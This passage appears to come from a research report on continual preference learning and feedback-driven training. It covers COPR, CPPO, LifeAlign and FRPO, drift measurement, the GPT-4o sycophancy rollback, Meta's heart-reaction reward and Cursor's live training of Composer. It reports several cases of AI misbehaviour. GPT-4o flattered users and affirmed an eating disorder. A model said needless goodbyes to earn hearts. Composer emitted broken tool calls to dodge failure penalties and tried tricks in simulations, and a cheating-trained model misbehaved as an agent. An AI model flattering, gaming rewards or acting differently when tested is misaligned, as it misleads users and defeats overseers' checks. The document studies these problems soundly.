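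The company also changed the questions it asked annotators in response to user feedback, new features and new faults. Labels from different versions could therefore reflect different instructions as well as different preferences. Higher engagement shows only that people used the chatbot more, and a seven-day trial is too short to reveal a slow change in what they want from it.

The repeated questions that help distinguish drift from unsteady views could also help the developer decide whether to pool old and new comparisons or discount the old ones. Pooling makes sense if current annotators reverse year-old choices about as often as day-old ones. If they reverse the year-old choices much more often, the developer should discount the old comparisons or collect new labels for them. Checking each subject separately would show where this is necessary, so that the reward model does not lose data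 on arithmetic because tastes in tone have changed.

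## Learning new preferences without losing old ones

A company may be unable to afford to retrain a model on all its comparisons whenever new data arrive, or it may have to delete users' data. People who adapt a published model often never had the original data. The alternative to retraining on everything is to keep training the existing model on each new set of preferences while protecting what it learned from earlier ones.

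Engineers usually preserve old preferences while training a model on new ones by replaying stored examples or by regularisation, which adds a penalty for changing the model. One well-known form of regularisation, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates how much each weight matters to the old tasks and penalises changes to the important ones more heavily.

*COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Its method, Continual Optimal Policy Regularization, keeps a sample of old examples and records how strongly the model should favour each reply in them.

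### How COPR sets a target

The policy that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the reply's reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over every possible reply, so that the probabilities add up to 1. COPR uses the policy from the end of the previous task as the reference model.

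Nobody can calculate Z(x), because a language model can write too many replies. COPR therefore considers only the replies that people have ranked for a given prompt, and works with each one's share of their combined probability, so Z(x) cancels out.

COPR also has no reward model, so it turns the replies' ranks into reward scores. It spaces the scores evenly from −a to +a, which gives three ranked replies the scores −a, 0 and +a. Zhang and colleagues justify the even spacing by showing that a Bradley–Terry reward model produces roughly this pattern early in its training. For each prompt, they draw the value of a at random between 0 and 1, with larger values more likely when there are more replies. The scores therefore preserve the order of the replies but not how strongly people preferred one to the next.

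Suppose the previous policy is twice as likely to write reply A as reply B, but people prefer B. If a equals β, the formula multiplies B's probability by 2.7 and divides A's by 2.7. The ratio of B's probability to A's rises from 0.5 to about 3.7, so B's target share is 79%.

COPR trains the policy to match that share by minimizing the squared difference between the logarithms of the actual and target shares, so the loss is lowest when the two match. DPO's loss instead keeps falling as the gap between two replies widens, so training can push B's share towards 100%, and replaying the same stored examples pushes it further.

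A policy could match every target share while making every ranked reply less likely and unranked replies more likely. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues also train the policy directly on the top-ranked reply.

### Protecting earlier tasks

COPR stores some of each task's examples, 5% in the main experiments, along with their target shares. The shares add only a few numbers per example, and storing them means the old models never have to run again. While the policy learns the next task, its average distance from each earlier task's stored targets must not exceed what it was when the new task began.

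A Lagrange multiplier enforces each of these limits by weighting the penalty for exceeding it. If the policy moves too far from the stored targets for summarising, the weight for that limit grows and later updates pull the policy back. If the policy stays within the limit, the weight shrinks, leaving more room for the new task.

### How COPR compares with other methods

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three tasks in turn: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarising Reddit posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. They scored the replies to 1,000 test prompts from 0 to 1, using a different scoring model for each task.

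The researchers measured forgetting by backward transfer, which is the average change in the model's score on earlier tasks from just after it learned each one to the end of all training. A negative average means the model got worse at old tasks. The comparison included CPPO, an earlier method designed for the same purpose (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024).

| Method | Questions | Summaries | Reviews | Average | Backward transfer |
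|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, retrained on all the data | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 | not applicable |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| DPO with replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.742 | −0.031 |
| Training on example answers with EWC | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.645 | 0.736 | −0.013 |

COPR came within about 0.01 of full retraining, mostly because of its limits for old tasks. Its average fell to 0.712 without those limits. It was 0.752 with ordinary replay instead and 0.759 with the multipliers fixed at 1.

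EWC forgot less than COPR but also scored lower on every task. A model that never learned a task well has less to forget, so low forgetting alone does not show that a method works well. When the researchers stopped training COPR directly on top-ranked replies, its forgetting and final score also both fell slightly.

Replay with DPO also made the model's writing more repetitive. Only 42% of the word pairs in its text were distinct, compared with 66% for COPR and 69% for human writing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to DPO widening the gap between stored replies without limit.

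COPR did not keep its lead in a second test, which split one dataset's 18 subject areas into three groups and trained on each group in turn. CPPO averaged 0.890, ahead of full retraining at 0.879 and COPR at 0.877. Results for an earlier version of COPR, described in *COPR* (2024), also varied with the order of the three original tasks. Backward transfer ranged from −0.006 to −0.049, though the final average stayed between 0.762 and 0.784. Storing 10% of old examples instead of 1% raised the average only from 0.764 to 0.784.

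### Choosing what to preserve

COPR trains the policy to stay close to every stored target, whereas CPPO (Continual Proximal Policy Optimization) varies how strongly it preserves the old policy's behavior from reply to reply. CPPO adapts PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. It gives each reply generated in training two weights, one for learning from the reply and one for preserving the old policy's probability of generating it. Both weights depend on how likely the policy was to generate the reply and how much reward the reply earned.

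| Reply | Learning weight | Preservation weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, high reward | Raised | Raised | The policy already does well here |
| Likely, low reward | Raised | Lowered | The policy should write it less often |
| Unlikely, high reward | Raised | Lowered | The policy should write it more often |
| Unlikely, low reward | Lowered | Lowered | The example is probably noise |

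All other replies keep the ordinary weights. In the original test, a small GPT-2 model learned to summarise Reddit posts, first about relationships and then about other subjects such as travel and cooking. The final summaries scored 3.21 points on a larger reward model, compared with 2.61 for ordinary PPO and 2.67 for retraining on both sets. During the second task, scores on the relationship posts rose by 0.16, but fell by 0.08 with ordinary PPO.

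Both tasks involved summarising, so progress on one could help the other. CPPO did worse on COPR's three dissimilar tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its reward model, which must also learn each task in turn without forgetting the last. Measures other than the reward model's score gave mixed results. CPPO's summaries overlapped less with human-written ones than those from full retraining did, but in a separate test on 100 posts, people rated CPPO's summaries higher than ordinary PPO's.

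*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) protects old preferences in two other ways. The first is to multiply the DPO loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded choice, so that training concentrates on comparisons the model gets wrong. The weight is 0.25 if the model is undecided, 0.78 if it favours the wrong reply by 2 points, and 0.01 if it favours the right one by 2 points. LifeAlign applies this loss to new comparisons and a store of old ones together.

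LifeAlign filters the change in the model's weights after each task. It first discards the smallest components of the change as noise, keeping 90% of its total strength. It then compares what is left with the changes from earlier tasks. It halves any part that lies in the same directions as those changes, because that part could interfere with them, and keeps the rest in full.

Li and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six tasks in sequence, including harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness. An AI judge scored the answers out of 100.

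| Method | Final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All six tasks trained together | 57.0 | not applicable |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| Replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| CPPO, as rerun by Li and colleagues | 46.1 | −10.2 |
| L2P, which learns separate prompts | 34.0 | +3.3 |

Most of the protection came from filtering the weight changes. Backward transfer was almost exactly zero with the filter but not the new loss, and −4.5 with the new loss but not the filter. LifeAlign did not prevent forgetting on a Mistral model, where its backward transfer was −1.7, although its final score was still the highest of the three methods tested. Li and colleagues did not compare LifeAlign with COPR, so their results don't show which is better.

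### When an old preference no longer holds

All three benchmarks score an old task by the preferences people had when the model first learned it. This is reasonable when the tasks don't conflict. People who want cheerful film reviews still want good answers to questions, so if the answers get worse, the model has lost something. The benchmarks cannot show what happens when people change what they want from the same task.

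Suppose a man uses a chatbot to help him in a new job. In March he picks long answers over short ones because he wants everything explained. By September he knows the work and picks short answers. The chatbot was equally likely to write either at first. If a again equals β, COPR's target after his March choices is 88% long answers. His September choices shift the odds back by the same amount, so the new target is an even split.

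But the stored target from March is still 88%. As the chatbot starts to write shorter answers, it moves away from that target, and the multiplier grows and pulls it back. Even if the chatbot reached an even split, a test based on his March choices would count the change as forgetting, although he would now like it to shift further toward shorter answers.

LifeAlign could have the same problem. As the chatbot learned to write short answers, the replayed comparisons from March would look like mistakes, so training would give them more weight. Learning to write short answers might also mean moving the model's weights back along the directions they moved in March. LifeAlign would then halve the change, because its filter doesn't distinguish reversing an earlier change from damaging it by accident.

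Whether the chatbot has forgotten something depends on what the man wants now:

| | He still prefers long answers | He now prefers short answers |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot still writes long answers | Successful retention | Out-of-date behaviour |
| The chatbot now writes short answers | Forgetting | Justified change |

A test that uses only the choices people made in March can show whether the chatbot's behaviour has changed, but not whether people's preferences have. It therefore counts out-of-date behaviour as success and justified change as failure. To find out which preferences have changed, a developer has to ask people the old questions again. If the chatbot's behaviour has changed on 100 old prompts and people now prefer the new reply on 30 of them, the other 70 may be cases of forgetting. A single score for backward transfer would have combined all 100.

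One argument for continual learning is that preferences change. In their CPPO paper, Zhang and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, when public views and government policies changed between the first outbreak and herd immunity, and argue that a model should follow these changes. But their test moves from one set of subjects to another without a reversal like this, and a single judge trained on all the preferences scores both sets.

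Asking a user again what he prefers doesn't settle every case. He may now want short answers at work but still want long ones when he plans a holiday, so deleting all his earlier choices would go too far. Some behaviour, such as refusing to help someone build a weapon, should stay the same even when a user's preferences change. Developers therefore have to decide which stored preferences can expire and who can change them. This is easier when feedback is stored as text outside the model's weights, where someone can find and edit it.

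### Training a policy to survive later updates

Fine-tuning a model on something harmless, such as arithmetic, can also weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. This is a loss, because people's preferences about those requests have not changed. COPR, CPPO and LifeAlign can prevent it only if whoever does the later training uses them. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) describes Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), which instead prepares the model before that training.

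FRPO maximises the lowest reward among all policies whose KL divergence from the current policy, averaged across prompts, is within a set limit. It assumes nothing about the later training except that it will not move the policy too far.

Checking every nearby policy would be impossible, but the researchers show that the worst case depends only on the rewards of the current policy's own replies. For a fixed value of λ, FRPO replaces the average reward for a prompt with this expression, and keeps the usual KL penalty:

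−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

The smaller λ is, the more low rewards count. As λ grows, the expression approaches the ordinary average. Suppose one policy always receives a reward of 0.8, while another receives 1 on 80% of its replies and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.8, but with λ at 0.2 the steady policy scores 0.8 and the uneven one scores only 0.32. A later update could easily make the uneven policy's zero-reward replies more common, whereas the steady policy has no such replies.

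Sabbaghi and colleagues built FRPO on GRPO, an algorithm that generates several replies to each prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. They trained Mistral and Qwen models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned them on general instructions or school mathematics. After this fine-tuning, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models did. Learning less mathematics does not explain the difference, since the Mistral model scored 56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO after the mathematics training.

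The researchers also tested whether models kept their mathematical ability after training on computer code. Models trained with GRPO and FRPO both started at 73.0% on a mathematics test. After the code training, the GRPO model scored 42.3% and the best FRPO model 64.5%, so FRPO prevented most of the loss. Their coding scores were almost identical, at 62.5% and 62.4%.

The benefit depended on λ. The model kept 54.6% with λ at 0.1 but only 44.5% with λ at 10. The best value was 2, ten times the best value for safety training. The spread of the rewards was also about ten times larger in mathematics, which fits the theory's prediction that λ should grow with that spread.

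FRPO assumes that the original reward is still right. When Sabbaghi and colleagues later trained their models to be more helpful, those with small values of λ kept more of their safety but gained slightly less helpfulness. A company that decided its chatbot refused too much might find the refusals harder to undo. The experiments cover only one later stage of training. Repeated small updates could move a model further than FRPO is designed to handle, and its behaviour could then decay over months.

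### Measuring changes that nobody intended

Since protection is incomplete, developers also need to detect what an update has damaged. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. He objects that studies of drift in these tendencies often report a rise in bad answers, for example from 0.4% to 0.9%, without showing how much the rate would vary for an unchanged model.

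Kaplan's instrument is a set of questions with procedures for judging how far to trust the results. Thirty questions test whether a model turns down resources or powers that its task doesn't require. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings, which the analysis treats as one item because their answers are related. A further 35 questions are harmful requests from a standard benchmark. An AI judge classifies the answers.

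Kaplan included a question only if he thought no reasonable reviewer would dispute the right answer. He could therefore count a shift away from that answer as a loss without asking whether users had changed their minds. The same approach would not work for answer length, which has no undisputed standard.

The instrument first compares two sets of answers from the same model. The difference should be zero, so any difference it measures shows how much apparent drift is noise. To check the instrument, Kaplan then produced drift of known strength by fine-tuning two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice in which the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. When the instrument finds no change, it reports how large a change it could have missed.

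The instrument could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' own variation between answers, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. Harmful advice had a far larger effect than correct advice, making the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

A single overall score can miss changes in individual aspects of behaviour. In a preliminary run on seven aspects, two shifted clearly while the overall score did not move. If one aspect gets worse by 14 points and the other six stay the same, the average falls by only 2 points, which is close to the noise, and an improvement elsewhere could cancel even that. Kaplan wrote new questions for the two aspects before the main experiments to avoid merely repeating a chance result.

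Drift in the Qwen model could also go unnoticed when the model reasoned step by step before answering. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice until more than three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew, and readings of its internal activity showed the same trend. An operator who turned reasoning off to save money could therefore expose drift that the developer's tests had missed. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

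These experiments used two small models and deliberately harmful training, so they don't show how much drift ordinary updates cause. The questions also look like tests, and a model may behave differently in real use. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Further safety training made its chat answers look acceptable, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tests an updated model only in chat could miss this kind of damage.

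## Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI had not intended this change and did not catch it in testing. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

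In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI blamed the episode on focusing too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

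According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. One user complained in a forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a more dangerous case reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT's reply included the line "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

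### How a second reward can change the winner

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The company tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among them an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI had already used such data in training, so the update apparently changed how directly the data affected the model.

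OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had likely amplified the shift, because such feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI did not give the weights in either account or describe a test that removed one change at a time, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

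This example uses invented numbers to show how the mechanism could work. A man asks ChatGPT whether to put his savings into a café. A candid reply points out that his plan leaves out the rent, and a flattering reply praises his courage. The main reward is 1.0 for the candid reply and 0.7 for the flattering one, while the thumbs reward is 0.4 and 0.8, respectively. The total is the main reward plus w times the thumbs reward. The last column assumes a starting policy that writes both replies equally often and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1.

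| Weight w | Candid total | Flattering total | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 27% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 73% |

The main reward's scores are the same in every row, but the flattering reply has the higher total once w exceeds 0.75. Flattery becomes more common even before that point, while the candid reply's total is still higher.

Testing each change separately can miss this combined effect. Suppose the candid reply starts with a lead of 0.3 and each of three changes reduces it by 0.15. With any one change, the candid reply still leads and the trained model flatters 18% of the time. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.15 and the model flatters 82% of the time.

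Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general condition for such shifts. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and divide the starting model's replies into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Training with reward r and a KL penalty of weight β makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the agreeing replies. When the penalty is strong, this amounts to the agreeing replies having a higher average reward.

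When the penalty is weaker, a few very high scores can decide the result. Suppose every correcting reply scores 1, while agreeing replies score 0 nine times in ten and 5 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.5. If the starting model agrees half the time, training with β at 5 reduces agreement to 49%, while training with β at 1 raises it to 85%. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect agreement to fall in both cases.

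Shapira and colleagues also show that a model that almost never agrees with a false belief has little sycophancy to amplify. They derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level. To apply it, a developer must know when a user's belief is false, which is much easier to judge for arithmetic than for a family quarrel.

### Why the checks missed the problem

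OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before a launch. Results from its offline tests, fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. Its safety tests focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, but flattery put ordinary users asking for advice at risk.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users given the update with those of people using the old version. The test group seemed to like the update. But OpenAI's A/B test metrics include thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to increase. A good result was therefore weak evidence that the reward was working as intended.

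The fourth check was hands-on testing by experts, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no launch test measured it. The company's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the launch process.

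OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers had noticed a problem that the measurements didn't detect, so a team should find out what is bothering its testers before it relies on numbers that may not measure the same thing. But one case can't show how often a company should delay a launch because of such impressions, and OpenAI gave no record of how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

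### What OpenAI promised and did

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to publish the known limitations of each update. In its first account, it had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several default personalities.

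When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes designed to reduce sycophancy. But GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic in tests with requests for personal advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested a later model, GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions on three sets of questions in which users stated their views. The model agreed with the user 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

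Many users also disliked losing GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that they complained GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport with the older model, and that OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a version of ChatGPT whose personality could be closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o, and said it should act like a friend only if the user wanted that. But users who choose a friendly chatbot are not necessarily asking to be told that a bad plan is good.

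### Meta's experiment with a heart button

Meta has published the kind of figures that OpenAI left out. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that Meta researchers trained partly on "Love" reactions, which Meta AI users give by holding down on a message and choosing a heart.

Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get one, using a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. The link was weaker for thumbs-up. But people who enjoy a chatbot may both press hearts and return, so the link doesn't show that earning more hearts would bring people back.

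Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often people reacted with a heart. None of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so this result could not show what would happen when a version was.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

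| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The smaller increase has a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 19%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many.

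Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a fall of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time. The loss is modest, but it contradicts the paper's claim that the training maintained helpfulness.

The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request.

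The model also learned to say goodbye. Users often give a heart when a pleasant conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version that weighted hearts more heavily sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Hearts increased, as the reward model had predicted, so the mistake was treating them as a measure of a good reply.

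Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the training never scored the same reply for both hearts and helpfulness. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. That should discourage needless goodbyes but still allow the model to say goodbye when a user is leaving.

### Whether people prefer sycophantic replies

Meta's chatbot became warmer, which is not the same as agreeing with people when they are wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of agreement directly. In one experiment, 800 people each described a real conflict from their lives to a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done.

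People who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply from the chatbot, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

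These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they show that people prefer approval to disapproval but do not show whether people prefer flattery to tactful honesty. Naveed and Fain instructed versions of GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared them with an ordinary version that had no special instructions. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions with one version. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 on a five-point scale with the objective version and 4.41 with the ordinary one. Neither sycophantic version was rated clearly higher than the ordinary one.

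The researchers separately tested whether each version still answered correctly when a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. The objective version ended with 82% of its answers correct, the ordinary version with 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version with 9%. People's ratings therefore did not distinguish between a version that usually resisted and one that nearly always gave in, although the raters had not seen this test.

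The objective version may have put people off by seeming cold or by disagreeing with them, and Naveed and Fain can't say which. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied agreement and warmth separately. People rated affirming replies higher in quality, while a warm, human-like style made no clear difference. This suggests that agreement itself pleases people, at least in personal disputes.

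A reply that agrees with the user can also be right, and people may prefer it for that reason. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied three public datasets of human choices using an AI judge, which rated how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The judge matched human labels about 92% of the time.

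In Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%, with ties in the rest. The difference was 11 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries compared replies. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own prompts, so their votes resemble thumbs data more closely than the other two datasets do.

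Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is too weak and uneven to support the simple explanation that feedback teaches models to flatter. But training can magnify a weak preference, as in the example of law and teaching. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply wins 59% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons. If the replies differed only in how agreeable they were, a policy that initially chose each reply half the time would choose the more agreeable one 97% of the time after training with the same KL weight of 0.1.

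Other stages of training can also make a model sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from raw text and example answers, their sycophancy scores on every benchmark were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These results suggest that human preferences are unlikely to be the only cause of sycophancy. They do not contradict OpenAI's explanation, because OpenAI was explaining why one version was more sycophantic than the last, and none of the three models had a new thumbs reward added to an existing system.

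Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect in tests of 14 models with simulated users, where placing a profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

### What a button press records

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply enough to press a button at that moment. A thumbs-down is often more useful because, as OpenAI notes, it usually means something went wrong. A developer can read the conversation and look for the fault without using the rating as a reward.

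Neither button records why a person pressed it. A person may press thumbs-up because a reply was correct, because it was kind or because it ended the conversation pleasantly, and a reward model will learn whichever features correlate with the presses. The absence of a press is even harder to interpret, as it was with Cobot, yet Meta counted every message without a heart as a negative example in its training data. Feedback inferred from behaviour, such as whether a programmer keeps an edit, is more plentiful but can be just as ambiguous.

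People also press the button before they know how the advice will turn out. Suppose a woman asks whether she was right to miss her sister's wedding. The chatbot assures her that she was, and she presses thumbs-up. A month later the sisters are still not speaking, and she may wish the chatbot had suggested calling her sister, but her thumbs-up remains in the training data.

Asking her again at that point would only partly help. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that the reply may have made her more certain that she was right, so she might still approve of it for that reason. A developer can judge some parts of a reply without the user's opinion. For example, anyone who reads the café owner's plan can check whether it leaves out the rent, regardless of whether he liked hearing about it.

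## Cursor's coding model, updated from user behaviour several times a day

Programmers give feedback on AI-written code when they keep it, rewrite it, delete it or complain, even if they never rate it. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses these reactions to train Composer, a model that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from early 2026, that Cursor can release a new version of the model as often as every five hours.

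### The five-hour loop

Each cycle has six steps:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, to users who let the editor choose a model for them.
2. The editor records how those users respond, which produces billions of tokens of data (a token is a word or part of one).
3. Cursor turns the responses into reward signals.
4. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and makes the changes.
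5. It runs the new checkpoint through several sets of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
6. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

This pace is possible because most requests are still short, so Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues say that a simulation can imitate the programmer's computer quite well but not the programmer, and that a model of the user would add errors. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and tries tricks in the simulated one to earn more reward.

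Cursor first used live training on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. In September 2025, Cursor reported that releasing a Tab checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers typed as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

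### Why Cursor wants on-policy data

Frequent updates keep the data on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that users are reacting to the version being trained. Tab is trained with policy gradient, a method that estimates how a small change in the policy would affect its average reward. The estimate is accurate only if replies appear in the data as often as the current policy would produce them.

Engineers can correct for old data by weighting each reply by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. But a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound over a long reply. If the new policy makes each token of a 1,000-token reply 1% more likely, the reply gets a weight of about 21,000, and a few such replies could dominate an update.

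Jackson and colleagues say that the reward is noisy even with on-policy data, so each update needs a large batch. They add that older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps, as on the overoptimisation curve. With fresh data, users react to the exaggerated behaviour, and their reactions can reduce it. This works only if users notice the fault and the reward reflects their reaction.

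### Results for Composer 1.5

Cursor reports these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The company published these figures itself, without error bars, sample sizes or starting rates. If 80% of edits had stayed in the code before, a relative rise of 2.28% would raise that to just under 82%. About 7,500 independent edits in each group would usually be enough to detect that change. With Cursor's traffic, the company could collect that many quickly, so chance is probably not the main concern.

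Faster replies may have reduced complaints even if the code was no better. Both measures of user behaviour also resemble the reactions that Cursor trains on, and OpenAI's test of its sycophantic update had the same weakness.

### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format that the editor carries out. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

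For example, suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1 point. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, a genuine attempt earns −0.6 points on average (0.2 − 0.8). A broken call earns 0 because Cursor discards the example, so it is the better option. On a task that Composer completes 80% of the time, a genuine attempt earns +0.6 on average, which is better than a broken call.

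Training can teach this habit without rewarding a broken call. Each failed attempt makes similar attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, all other responses become more likely, including broken calls. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick, but AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) points out that the model doesn't need to know it is gaming anything.

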